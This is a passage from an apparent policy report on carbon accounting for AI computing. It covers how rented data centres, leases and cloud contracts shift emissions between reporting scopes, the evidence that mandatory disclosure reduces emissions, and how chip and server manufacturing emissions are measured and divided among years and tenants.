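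E-liability accounting needs cooperation from suppliers, too. A chip factory may buy from hundreds of firms in many countries, and it would have to estimate emissions for any that provided no figure. The factory would then pass those estimates down the chain within a total that looked measured. The GHG Protocol openly allows estimates, and companies following it are asked to state how much of each category is based on supplier data.

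The system also does not settle how to divide shared emissions. The cloud provider needs a rule for emissions from hours when nobody rents the machine, and the developer needs one for dividing training emissions among the answers its model will give. If training added 40,000 tonnes to the developer's accounts and it expected the model to give 100 billion answers, it would assign 0.4 grams to each. If it retired the model after 50 billion, 20,000 tonnes would not be assigned to any answer.

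The two sides have moved closer in practice. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development, one of GHG Protocol's founders, also runs the Partnership for Carbon Transparency, which sets common rules for suppliers to share product-level footprints with their customers. A cloud provider could use these figures in its Scope 3 report, and suppliers could pass an accelerator's footprint along the chain, much as Kaplan and Ramanna suggest. A disclosure law could build on this exchange by requiring it only for the few purchases that dominate AI's emissions, such as accelerators, memory and computing time.

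### Whether compulsory reporting reduces emissions

Critics also ask what the reports achieve. The California Air Resources Board estimates that reporting would cost each company up to $200,000 a year, or less than $400 million in total for 1,971 companies. Suppliers would also spend money answering requests for data. The total expense could be good value if emissions fell by several per cent, but not if companies merely published numbers.

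The best evidence that compulsory disclosure reduces emissions comes from rules on companies' own emissions. Since 2013, the UK has required its listed companies to state their greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (2021), Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues compared British companies that had plants in the EU's emissions trading system with similar European companies that the UK rule did not cover. They used the trading system's records of both groups' emissions before and after 2013. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, without a significant change in their gross margins.

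The result is striking because the public could already look up each plant's emissions. The disclosure requirement added a company total to a document that directors approved and investors read. Comparing the two groups also helps separate the effect of disclosure from that of the carbon price, which both groups paid, but it can't completely rule out other British policies or events that affected only one group.

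In the United States, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has generally required facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the data. Sorabh Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023) found that facilities' emissions fell by 7.9% after disclosure. His evidence suggests that publication let managers compare their plants with their competitors'.

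Yang, Muller and Liang examined power plants under the same programme in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021). Plants that had to report reduced their carbon dioxide emission rates by about 7% relative to plants that did not. But companies that owned plants in both groups appeared to shift emissions from the reporting plants to the others. A study that looked only at the reporting plants would have overstated the benefit.

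These results are in line with the 7% to 8% that the Ninth Circuit credited for Scopes 1 and 2, but they provide little evidence about Scope 3. The researchers could detect a cut because they had separate records of the plants' emissions. A Scope 3 report often contains no such measurement, so its total can fall because a company paid its suppliers less or switched to a different industry average. When California defended its law, few governments had required Scope 3 reports for long enough to study their effects, which partly explains the lack of evidence.

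### Applying the evidence to AI developers

An AI developer only partly resembles the companies in these studies. If it runs gas turbines at its own data centre, it has fuel to save and direct emissions to report, as a power plant does. If it buys electricity, it can lower its market-based Scope 2 figure by buying certificates, which may not change the local grid's emissions. The British and American studies tracked facilities' direct emissions, which certificates can't lower.

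The studies measured cuts relative to what would otherwise have happened, so a fast-growing developer's emissions could still rise under disclosure. If they were going to double from one million to two million tonnes, an 8% cut would leave them at 1.84 million. Disclosure would have prevented 160,000 tonnes of emissions, but the developer's annual reports would show an 84% increase.

Comparing emissions with competitors may also be harder for AI developers than for power plant managers, who can find many plants that make the same product. Only a few companies develop the largest models, and their total emissions depend on how many customers they serve and how much research they do. Disclosing energy per standard task would allow closer comparisons, although none of these studies tested such a rule.

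The shifting that Yang, Muller and Liang found supports the case for including rented computing. A developer that had to report only Scopes 1 and 2 could lower its reported total by moving work from its own data centre to a cloud provider. If it moved 500,000 MWh on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, its reported Scope 2 emissions would fall by 200,000 tonnes. The provider would report those emissions if the law covered it, but otherwise they would not be publicly reported.

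To test the effect of Scope 3 reporting, researchers could use suppliers' meter readings instead of customers' reports. They could compare chip factories that sell mainly to companies required to report Scope 3 emissions with similar factories that sell mainly to other buyers, before and after the requirement began. If the first group cut its emissions faster, California or another state would have the evidence the Ninth Circuit found missing.

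## Who reports the emissions of a rented data centre

A developer with full use of a rented data centre can still leave its electricity out of Scopes 1 and 2, depending on the type of contract and how the developer draws its organisational boundary. A law based on company reports therefore has to specify which company counts the machines as its own. Reporting by data centre avoids this question because the operator reports the site's electricity regardless of who rents it. A model's footprint should include the electricity whichever company reports it, but the developer still needs someone to supply the figure. Critics of compulsory supply-chain reporting would let governments require figures only for a company's own operations, so their approach also needs a clear rule on which operations those are.

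An invented example gives a sense of the amounts. A developer has the use of 100,000 accelerators for a year. Each draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, on a grid that emits 0.35 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour:

100,000 × 1.2 kW × 8,760 hours = about 1.05 billion kWh, or 1.05 terawatt-hours

1.05 billion kWh × 0.35 kg = about 368,000 tonnes

Assume that making the machines emitted another 30,000 tonnes.

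### Halls, dedicated clusters and cloud hours

A developer that leases a hall gets part or all of a building, with power and cooling, and installs its own servers. A developer that rents a dedicated cluster uses servers that the provider owns and reserves for it for months or years. A developer that buys cloud hours gets only computing time, on machines that the provider chooses and can give to another customer an hour later.

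GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group Full TWG Meeting #7* (2026), a set of slides for the group revising the Corporate Standard, summarises the test financial accountants use to tell a lease from a service. A customer has a "right of use" if it gets substantially all the economic benefits from using an identified asset and can direct how that asset is used. A rented data hall will usually pass this test, but a contract for cloud hours usually fails because it identifies no particular machine.

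A contract for a dedicated cluster could be a lease or a service. It looks like a lease if it names the racks and lets the developer decide what runs on them, and like a service if the provider promises only a quantity of computing and may move the work to other machines. Both kinds of contract could supply the same accelerators in the same building at the same price.

Anthropic has several kinds of contracts, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters under a "cloud services agreement" that runs to May 2029, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic also has a 20-year lease with TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, which TeraWulf will deliver in 2027 and 2028. A separate financing company bought Google's chips and leases them to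 Anthropic. The titles of these contracts don't determine how to account for them, so the SpaceX agreement could contain a lease if it gives Anthropic the use of identified machines.

### How the lease rules assign the electricity

The Scope 3 Standard's appendix on leased assets divides leases into two types. A finance lease gives the tenant the risks and rewards of ownership as well as the use of the asset. Any other lease is an operating lease.

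Under a finance lease, the tenant reports the emissions from the data centre's electricity in Scope 2, however it sets its reporting boundary, and the landlord reports them in Scope 3. Under an operating lease, a tenant that uses operational control reports them in Scope 2, while one that uses financial control or equity share reports them in Scope 3, Category 8. The landlord under the same lease reports them in Scope 3, Category 13 if it uses operational control, and in Scope 2 otherwise.

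As with the cheese factory, these rules fit together only if both companies use the same approach. Suppose a landlord leases the developer the 100,000 accelerators and the building around them under an operating lease:

| Developer's approach | Landlord's approach | Developer's Scope 2 | Landlord's Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Operational control | 368,000 t | 0 t |
| Financial control | Financial control | 0 t | 368,000 t |
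| Operational control | Financial control | 368,000 t | 368,000 t |
| Financial control | Operational control | 0 t | 0 t |

If a developer used financial control for an operating lease and its landlord used operational control, both would put the 368,000 tonnes in Scope 3 and neither would count them in Scope 2. California's proposed rules allow this combination because each company may choose its own approach, and it could easily happen. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record members of the working group saying that landlords in some sectors and countries mostly use operational control and put their tenants' emissions in Scope 3.

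The appendix also takes its definition of an operating lease from a US accounting standard of 1976. Newer accounting rules put most leases of more than 12 months on the tenant's balance sheet, even when the tenant doesn't take on the risks of ownership. A developer could therefore record a 20-year data centre lease as an asset in its accounts while reporting the data centre's electricity use as its landlord's.

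A tenant with operational control reports emissions from fuel burned by equipment inside its leased space, including gas turbines, under Scope 1. If the landlord runs the turbines on land outside the lease, the landlord reports their emissions under Scope 1, and the tenant that uses the power reports them under Scope 2. A customer that buys cloud hours from the same site reports the emissions from those hours under Scope 3.

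### Who has operational control

A company currently has operational control only if it has full authority over operating policies, and in many rented data centres no company has that authority over the whole site. The developer decides which jobs run and when, which determines most of the electricity use. The landlord chooses the electricity supplier, maintains the cooling and decides when to start the backup generators.

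The developer and the landlord can therefore reduce the emissions in different ways. If the developer in the example switched off a quarter of its accelerators, and the overheads fell in proportion, it would save about 92,000 tonnes a year. If the landlord switched to a supply that emitted 0.25 kg per kilowatt-hour instead of 0.35, it would save about 105,000 tonnes a year.

The GHG Protocol assumes that a tenant with an operating lease has operational control. A tenant that can show that it doesn't may move the emissions to Scope 3, as long as it discloses and justifies the decision. A developer could argue that it lacks control because the landlord's staff run the power and cooling. The landlord might still follow the usual rule and report emissions from the same electricity in its own Scope 3, because the standard doesn't require the two companies to agree.

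The companies could also divide the site's emissions by equipment. Suppose that 1 of the 1.2 kilowatts per accelerator goes to the servers and 0.2 to cooling and power losses. The developer would report about 307,000 tonnes in Scope 2 for the servers, and the landlord would report 61,000 for the rest. GHG Protocol leans towards this division in its latest lease proposals. The proposals cover emissions from using the leased asset itself and exclude building-level activities and services that the landlord manages, such as heating. They would probably exclude cooling too.

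GHG Protocol's December 2025 draft of the planned revision would also change the test for control from "full authority" to the "power or practical ability" to direct or carry out policies, processes or daily activities, especially those that affect emissions. Where several companies share a site, the one with the most power or ability would have control. This test would suit a dedicated cluster where the developer schedules every job, but it would be harder to apply at a site with its own gas plant, where the landlord's choice of fuel may affect emissions as much as the developer's workload.

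One working-group member asked in July 2026 whether a right of use includes the ability to improve energy efficiency or influence the energy supply. Another asked what happens when an asset has an owner, a leaseholder and a separate end user. This arrangement is common in AI, where a cloud provider may lease a building and rent the machines inside it to a developer. GHG Protocol's staff put off such cases until the group chooses a general rule for leases.

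### When chip manufacturing drops out of the report

The type of contract also affects whether the developer must report the emissions from making the accelerators. Under the GHG Protocol's minimum boundaries, Category 1 includes all cradle-to-gate emissions of a purchased service. Category 8 includes only the landlord's Scope 1 and 2 emissions from running a leased asset, so reporting the emissions from its manufacture is optional.

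The developer in the example could obtain the same computing in four ways:

| Arrangement | Running the machines (368,000 t) | Making the machines (30,000 t) | Reported in Scopes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the machines and runs the site | Scope 2 | Category 2, all in the year of purchase | 368,000 t |
| Leases them, with control | Scope 2 | Category 2 for a finance lease; no clear requirement for an operating lease | 368,000 t |
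| Leases them, without control | Category 8 | Optional | 0 t |
| Buys a cloud service | Category 1 | A share in Category 1, though the requirement is disputed | 0 t |

If a developer controls a data centre under an operating lease, neither Category 8 nor Category 2 clearly covers the emissions from building and equipping it. Category 8 applies only to leased assets outside the company's Scopes 1 and 2, and Category 2 applies to equipment that the company has "purchased or acquired". A finance lease fits Category 2 fairly well because the accounts treat the machines as the tenant's own, but an operating lease does not. A developer that leases only a hall and buys its own servers must report the emissions from manufacturing the servers under Category 2, but not those from constructing the building.

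A cloud customer would report only a share of the manufacturing emissions. If the accelerators last five years and the developer rents all of them, its share would be 6,000 tonnes a year. So in the first year, the developer could report 30,000 tonnes, 6,000 tonnes or nothing for the same accelerators.

The revision may remove the difference between Category 1 and Category 8. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Technical Working Group Meeting*, a set of slides from January 2026, reports a survey on the equipment that suppliers use to serve their customers. Of the 37 members who took a position, 20 wanted to keep reporting of emissions from the equipment's manufacture optional in every category, 10 wanted to require it in nearly all categories, and seven wanted to require it in some. Four of those seven chose Category 1 and five chose Category 8. GHG Protocol's staff planned to keep it optional. If the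 final standard does the same, developers could leave out emissions from the manufacture of accelerators they use under a cloud contract, as well as those they use under a lease without control. Only developers that bought their machines would clearly have to report these emissions.

Emissions from gas extraction could make a larger difference than those from chips. Category 1 includes the emissions from extracting and delivering the fuel behind the electricity, whereas the minimum for Category 8 covers only the landlord's Scopes 1 and 2. If the fuel supply added a tenth to the emissions in the example, a cloud customer would have to report another 37,000 tonnes that a tenant without control could omit. In the January survey, 21 of 39 members wanted to require reporting of these emissions in every category, which would remove the difference.

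In this example, omitting the manufacturing emissions matters much less than omitting the emissions from electricity. Over five years, the machines' electricity use would cause about 1.84 million tonnes of emissions, so manufacturing would account for less than 2% of the total. On a grid as clean as Sweden's, its share would be 22%.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its greenhouse-gas emissions by August 2026, the Bloomberg journalists Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) reported in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*. Both companies rent data-centre capacity, and their suppliers include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Raimonde and Maxwell pointed out that the two companies might class the emissions from this capacity as Scope 3. Their first reports under California's SB 253 would then leave out most of their emissions,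 because the Scope 3 requirement was not due to start until 2027.

Both companies said they were preparing. Anthropic was working with Watershed, a carbon-accounting company, to measure its company-wide footprint and comply with the law. OpenAI was coordinating with its data-centre partners. Neither company said in its statement how it would classify rented computing.

The deadline passed on 10 November. Marketplace reported six days later that neither company had published a carbon report before. But news coverage up to early December gives no emissions figures from their California filings and doesn't describe the boundaries they chose. The reports may exist but have attracted no attention, so it is unclear whether either company classed its rented data centres as Scope 3.

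Anthropic's other documents contain little information about its emissions. In *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, Ketan Joshi (2026), a climate writer and critic of the industry, discusses the company's S-1, the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. According to Joshi, Anthropic uses the S-1 to warn investors about volatile fossil-fuel prices and competition for gas, describes renewable energy as too expensive, and says that the physical effects of climate change may raise its costs. Joshi cites no emissions figure from the S-1 and says that Anthropic has never disclosed any environmental data. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has chapters on AI safety, democracy and prosperity, but none on energy or emissions.

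Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO*, reports that Anthropic also plans to rely on gas for its new data centres, and that it says little about what this means for the climate. Joshi reports that the company agreed in November 2026 to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, and estimates that they would emit about six million tonnes a year. They would emit roughly that much if they ran at full power all year and produced 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so the real figure could be much lower.

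If Anthropic owns and runs those generators, their emissions will be in its Scope 1. If a landlord takes over the generators and sells Anthropic the electricity, the emissions will be in the landlord's Scope 1 and, depending on the lease, in Anthropic's Scope 2 or Scope 3. Anthropic's reported emissions could therefore change by millions of tonnes even if nothing changes at the site.

A developer's share of emissions can be hard to find in its supplier's report. Anthropic, for example, rents computing from SpaceX, whose data centres in the Memphis area run on gas turbines. If SpaceX operates the turbines, it should report their emissions in Scope 1, along with those from its rockets and any other fuel it burns. Anthropic would report its share in Category 1 of Scope 3 if it treats the agreement as a cloud service. Readers couldn't tell from SpaceX's total alone how much came from running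 Anthropic's models.

### The effect of the court's ruling

When Raimonde and Maxwell wrote their article, classing rented computing as Scope 3 would have delayed disclosure in California by about a year. The appeals court has since found the Scope 3 requirement likely unconstitutional, so the delay is now indefinite. For now, California requires the developer in the example to report only its Scope 1 and 2 emissions.

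Before the ruling, the California Air Resources Board planned to include Category 1, but not Category 8, among the first five Scope 3 categories it would require. From 2027, a cloud customer would have had to report the 368,000 tonnes under Category 1, while a tenant without control, whose emissions fall under Category 8, could have left them out. Since the ruling, neither has to report them.

A landlord or cloud provider that SB 253 covers must report its own Scopes 1 and 2, which may include these emissions. But a landlord that uses operational control can treat the machines as the tenant's and put their electricity in Category 13, which is also part of Scope 3. The 368,000 tonnes would then be missing from every compulsory report in the state, even though the law covered both companies and both had followed the standard.

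### The proposed rules for leases

GHG Protocol wants to bring emissions reports closer to financial accounts. Under its December 2025 draft, a company would have financial control of whatever it consolidates in its financial statements. If this gave an incomplete picture, the company should also report emissions from operations over which it has only operational control, separately from its inventory total. A company that chose operational control instead, or left out the separate figures, would have to explain why. The draft recommends, but does not require, that the explanation compare the operations covered by each kind of control. If an AI developer included that comparison, readers would have some idea of what its choice had left out.

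Consolidation is mainly about subsidiaries, so leases need a rule of their own. The working group considered three options in July 2026. Option A follows the balance sheet, so a company reports the electricity in Scope 2 if it records the leased asset in its accounts. Option B follows the right of use. Option C applies the balance-sheet rule to companies that use financial control and the right-of-use rule to those that use operational control. For a developer that rents machines, the results would be:

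| Option | Lease of several years | Lease of 12 months or less | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: balance sheet | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
| B: right of use | Scope 2 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
| C, with financial control | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
| C, with operational control | Scope 2 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |

All three would improve on the current rules for long leases, because a developer with a 20-year lease could no longer move the emissions from its electricity to Scope 3 by choosing financial control and calling the contract an operating lease.

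The options treat short leases differently because accounting rules let companies leave leases of up to 12 months off the balance sheet. A developer that rented the 100,000 accelerators for a year at a time, and renewed four times, could keep 368,000 tonnes a year in Scope 3 under Option A. GHG Protocol gives similar examples from other industries, such as a fleet of vehicles on short leases that a company runs like a permanent one. A contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice might also count as short-term, even if it lasts for years.

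In an indicative poll of 42 members, 13 supported Option A, nine B and 12 C, while eight abstained. Supporters of following the accounts said this would make reports more consistent and easier to prepare. Others worried that large emissions would move into Scope 3, where they get less scrutiny. One member warned that a company could reduce its reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions by leasing assets it used to own, without changing its actual emissions. GHG Protocol's staff acknowledged this as a disadvantage of relying on the balance sheet.

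Option C would let a company choose whichever approach produced the better figure. Option B suits rented AI computing best, because it assigns the electricity to the company that decides how to use the machines, however long the contract lasts. But it could require landlords to depart from their financial accounts, and it wouldn't bring cloud services into Scope 2. A developer and its provider could also avoid the rule by writing a contract that didn't specify particular machines.

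### A fixed rule for dedicated capacity

Under the simplified reporting standards that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, a tenant must report the effects of using a leased asset as part of its own operations, while the landlord reports them as part of its value chain. The Commission gives the example of a leased factory, where the tenant uses the energy. A developer that leased a data centre could not move the electricity to Scope 3 on the grounds that the landlord's staff run the cooling. The rule covers only leases, so cloud services would still be in the developer's value chain. Raimonde and Maxwell expect the EU's company-reporting directive to cover both OpenAI and Anthropic by 2029, unless governments delay or weaken it again.

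An AI disclosure law could extend the EU's approach to cover dedicated cloud capacity. It could, for instance, require any developer that reserves at least one megawatt of computing for 30 days or more to report the electricity in Scope 2. Basing the rule on the amount reserved would stop companies from avoiding it through contracts that don't name specific machines. The provider would move the same electricity to its Scope 3, so that only one company counted it in Scope 2. Occasional cloud use, such as renting a few machines for an afternoon, would stay in the customer's Scope 3, which seems reasonable.

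In California, such a rule would probably end up in court. The state could argue that a developer's reserved cluster is part of its own operations, because the developer decides what every machine does. Business groups could answer that a state can't turn a supplier's emissions into the customer's by changing a definition. The appeals court did not have to decide how much of what a company rents counts as its own operations.

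A less contentious fix would be to copy Germany's duty to inform customers and require landlords and cloud providers to give each customer its electricity data. They should also provide data on the fuel burned in any on-site generators. Several members of GHG Protocol's working group also supported fuller Scope 3 disclosure by companies whose main business is leasing. Neither measure would require the developer to publish anything about its supplier, but both would make it harder for the developer to claim that the data were unavailable.

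The landlord should also tell the tenant which scope it reports the emissions from the tenant's electricity in. If the landlord had put the 368,000 tonnes in its own Scope 3, the developer and its auditor would know that no one would report them in Scope 2 unless the developer did.

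## Whether the footprint of making chips and servers can be measured and assigned

In the example of the 100,000 rented accelerators, making the machines emitted 30,000 tonnes, or 300 kg each. Published figures for AI hardware range from less than 200 kg to about 1.5 tonnes per accelerator. Much of that range comes from the choice of boundary, since some figures stop at the circuit board while others include the server, the storage and the cooling plant. A law that made companies report manufacturing emissions would have to specify the boundary, the year in which the emissions count, and how much of them a cloud provider assigns to each customer.

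### Where the emissions arise

Chip factories build circuits on discs of silicon called wafers, in hundreds of steps that use a great deal of electricity. They also etch the wafers and clean their equipment with fluorinated gases, some of which warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of the most advanced AI chips. Electricity accounts for about half of the emissions it reports for itself, according to *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

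An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Memory makers produce these chips on wafers too. Other firms then mount the packages on circuit boards with heat sinks, and server makers add ordinary processors, more memory, network cards and power supplies. The data centre needs storage, cooling equipment, concrete and steel.

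To add all this up, a life-cycle study chooses a unit, such as one graphics card, lists its parts and multiplies the quantity of each part by an emission factor. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, use a simple version for Nvidia's cards:

emissions = (processor area × 1.97 kg per cm²) + (memory × 1.84 kg per GB) + 33.4 kg

The last term covers the heat sink, the circuit board, the casing and the transport of components. For an Nvidia A100 with 40 GB of memory, the total is 123 kg, of which the processor accounts for about 16 kg and the memory for 74 kg.

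A chip designer can estimate manufacturing emissions more precisely because it has data that outsiders lack, such as the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If only half of them work, each working chip is assigned the emissions from making two. Schneider and colleagues, who work at Google, combined a research institute's model of a chip factory with Google's confidential data on chip size, yield and the treatment of fluorinated gases.

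*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives an idea of how much of the manufacturing footprint lies outside the accelerators. It covers the part of the French supercomputer Jean Zay that contains 1,456 Nvidia H100s. The last column shows each total divided by the assumed lifetime.

| Equipment | Manufacturing | Assumed life | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
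| Servers, including the H100s | 748 t | 10 years | 74.8 t |
| Storage | 541 t | 9 years | 60.1 t |
| Power supply | 268 t | 25 years | 10.7 t |
| Cooling | 612 t | 20 years | 30.6 t |
| Total | 2,169 t | | 176.2 t |

The study uses Nvidia's figure of 164 kg for each H100, so the accelerators account for 239 tonnes, or 11% of the total. Dividing the whole 2,169 tonnes by the number of accelerators gives about 1.5 tonnes each.

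Buildings can also add a large amount. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) uses an estimate of 1,829 tonnes for constructing a one-megawatt data centre, rising to 2,400 tonnes after 20 years of repairs and replacements. The servers in the example draw 100 megawatts. If emissions grew in proportion to power, building their data centre would emit about 183,000 tonnes, six times as much as making the accelerators. A very large site probably needs less concrete and equipment per megawatt than a small one, and the building will outlast several generations of chips.

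### What Nvidia and Google have published

Nvidia's *PCF Summary for NVIDIA HGX B200* (2025) gives a product carbon footprint for a board with eight B200 accelerators. Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* does the same for the previous generation. Both are cradle-to-gate figures for the board alone, so they leave out the rest of the server, the electricity the board will use and its disposal.

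| | HGX B200 | HGX H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole board | 2,274 kg | 1,312 kg |
| Per accelerator | 284 kg | 164 kg |
| Memory | 1,123 kg | 546 kg |
| Processors and other chips | 643 kg | 332 kg |
| Heat sinks and other cooling parts | 267 kg | 230 kg |
| Memory capacity | 1,440 GB | 640 GB |

Making the newer board emits 73% more, and more than half of the increase comes from memory. But the newer board can do 2.25 times as many 8-bit calculations per second, so manufacturing emissions per unit of computing power fell by about 23%. Nvidia's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* reports a 24% reduction across large AI workloads. A developer that replaced its old boards one for one would still have more emissions to report.

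The example's 300 kg per accelerator is close to Nvidia's figure for the B200, so the 30,000 tonnes covers little more than the boards.

Google's study has a wider boundary. Schneider and colleagues examined five versions of the tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's own accelerator, and included the host server and a share of the building. They left out racks, network equipment and separate storage. The embodied emissions range from 386 to 1,101 kg per chip. These are the figures for the two newest versions in the study:

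| Per chip | TPU v6e (2024) | TPU v5p (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Making and transporting the TPU | 323 kg | 585 kg |
| Making and transporting the host server | 260 kg | 299 kg |
| Building the data centre | 109 kg | 218 kg |
| Total embodied emissions | 692 kg | 1,101 kg |

Manufacturing emissions for the TPU v6e and its host server were nearly double those for the previous version, the v5e. Most of the increase came from the host server, whose memory tripled from 512 to 1,536 GB. A footprint that covered only the TPU would have missed that part.

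Both companies' figures are much better than those available in 2022, when researchers studying BLOOM made an early attempt to include hardware in a language model's footprint. They used a footprint of 150 kg for each GPU. Schneider and colleagues point out that the original source of that number had called it an "arbitrary carbon footprint value".

### Why the manufacturing share depends on the grid

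The share of a machine's lifetime emissions that comes from manufacturing is:

manufacturing share = M / (M + E × I)

M is the embodied emissions, E the electricity used over the machine's life and I the emissions per unit of electricity. Google's figures imply that one TPU v6e uses about 15.7 MWh over six years, including its share of the server and the cooling. Its 692 kg of embodied emissions can then be a small or a large part of the total:

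| Electricity | Grams per kWh | Emissions from electricity | Manufacturing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland's coal-heavy grid | 700 | 10,990 kg | 6% |
| Google's grids in 2023, location-based | 366 | 5,759 kg | 11% |
| The same grids, market-based | 135 | 2,141 kg | 24% |
| Sweden's grid | 20 | 314 kg | 69% |

The two sources are equal at about 44 grams per kWh. On any cleaner grid, making the v6e emits more than running it.

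The two middle rows describe the same chips in the same buildings. Google's purchases of clean power lower its market-based figure, so the manufacturing share more than doubles even though manufacturing emissions are the same. If a company bought certificates for all its electricity, manufacturing would be all of the machine's market-based footprint. Percentages are a bad basis for deciding whether a company may leave manufacturing out, because two companies with identical machines could get opposite answers depending on how many certificates they had bought.

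Cleaner power would also reduce emissions from the factories. Schneider and colleagues calculate that making a TPU would emit 47% less if the factories matched 90% of their electricity with carbon-free power, hour by hour and on the local grid. This assumes that half of manufacturing emissions come from electricity. But the factories are mostly in Asia, where the grids are further from carbon-free, and a cloud provider's own certificates don't make those grids cleaner.

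Manufacturing accounted for less than 2% of the 100,000 accelerators' emissions over five years. At the v5p's 1.1 tonnes per chip, it would be 110,000 tonnes, or about 6%. A report that left out manufacturing would therefore still cover most of the emissions if the chips ran on an average grid.

### The year-of-purchase rule

Under the GHG Protocol, companies count all the emissions from making equipment in the year they buy it, whereas financial accounting spreads a server's cost over its years of use. The climate-data company Ducky states the rule in its guide to Category 2: companies "should not depreciate, discount, or amortize the emissions" from making equipment. Schneider and colleagues read the Protocol's rules for companies the same way.

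A developer that bought the 100,000 accelerators in 2027 would therefore report 30,000 tonnes that year and nothing for them afterwards. If it could spread the emissions over five years, it would report 6,000 tonnes a year from 2027 to 2031.

The difference grows when a company is expanding. Suppose the developer buys 100,000 accelerators in 2027, 200,000 in 2028 and 300,000 in 2029, then stops:

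| Year | Accelerators in use | Reported in year of purchase | Spread over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100,000 | 30,000 t | 6,000 t |
| 2028 | 300,000 | 60,000 t | 18,000 t |
| 2029 | 600,000 | 90,000 t | 36,000 t |
| 2030 | 600,000 | 0 t | 36,000 t |

In 2030 the developer has its largest fleet but reports no emissions from making the hardware. A reader who saw only the total might think the company had become cleaner, when it had only stopped buying hardware. During a build-out, the rule instead makes each year's operations look more dependent on new hardware than they are.

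In Google's own figures, manufacturing made up about 25% of the TPUs' lifetime emissions under market-based accounting, but hardware suppliers accounted for about 32% of the whole company's emissions in 2023. Schneider and colleagues say the accounting method explains most of the gap, because the company inventory includes all of a new machine's manufacturing emissions when only a sixth of its life has passed. The inventory also covers phones and other products unrelated to AI.

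But the rule has two advantages. The factory released most of the gases shortly before the sale, so a purchase-year figure comes closer to what entered the atmosphere that year. The rule also requires no guess about how long the machines will last. The Jean Zay study assumes ten years for servers, and Google assumes six. With a six-year life, Jean Zay's servers would account for 125 tonnes a year instead of 75, so a company could lower its figure by assuming that its servers would last longer.

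A disclosure law could require both the purchase-year total and an annual share, with the assumed life of the hardware stated beside the share. The total would fit the existing company inventory, and the annual share would let readers compare one year with the next. A company that knows the total needs only its purchase records to calculate the annual share.

### Second-hand accelerators

The year-of-purchase rule is awkward for used equipment. If the developer sells its 100,000 accelerators after three years, it can't subtract any of the 30,000 tonnes it reported when it bought them.

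*DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running language models on discarded GPUs that cost about $60 each, calculates the buyer's share of manufacturing emissions in two ways. One counts the full emissions again and spreads them over the GPUs' second life. The other treats them as already "spent" and assigns none to the buyer.

If the buyer counted the full 30,000 tonnes again, used chips would appear to have the same manufacturing footprint as new ones, and the buyer would get no credit for avoiding new production. Counting nothing would make used chips appear to have no footprint, even though the seller may have spent the proceeds on new machines. If the emissions were spread over five years, the seller would have reported 18,000 tonnes by the time of the sale, and the buyer would report the remaining 12,000.

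GHG Protocol's Scope 3 working group may settle this, since its timetable set aside a session in April 2026 for recycling and second-hand goods.

### Dividing the emissions among tenants

A cloud provider that buys the accelerators reports all 30,000 tonnes in 2027. Its customers may rent the accelerators until 2031, so a provider that wants to give each customer a fair share of the emissions has to spread them over those years. The type of contract determines whether a customer has to report its share.

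Most methods first spread emissions over the years an asset is expected to last. Amazon's cloud business does this evenly over six years for server racks and 50 for buildings, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on how companies should account for the AI services they buy. Google assumes about 20 years for a data centre. If constructing a building emitted 100,000 tonnes, its tenants would share 2,000 tonnes a year under Amazon's assumption and about 5,000 under Google's.

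Power is a natural basis for dividing a building's emissions, because a site that supplies more power needs more electrical and cooling equipment. A tenant whose racks drew 30 of a site's 100 megawatts would be assigned 30% of the building's emissions for the year. Google appears to have used this method for its TPUs, since the building's share comes to about 0.4 kg per watt of average power for all five versions, though the chips differ greatly in size and speed.

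The white paper treats the customer's share of the hardware's output as the more fundamental basis for assigning emissions. A provider could measure that output in hours of accelerator use or in tokens processed. According to the paper, dividing emissions by time is a reasonable substitute when such data are missing, but it can misallocate them if a machine is much busier at some times in its life than at others.

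Dividing by use has its own problem, which is idle capacity. Suppose the provider has 6,000 tonnes to divide in one year. Developer A reserves 60,000 of the provider's 100,000 accelerators but runs them only half the time. Developer B reserves 20,000 and runs them constantly. The remaining 20,000 are kept available, but no customer uses them.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Stays with provider |
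|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all accelerators | 3,600 t | 1,200 t | 1,200 t |
| Share of reserved accelerators | 4,500 t | 1,500 t | 0 t |
| Share of hours actually used | 3,600 t | 2,400 t | 0 t |

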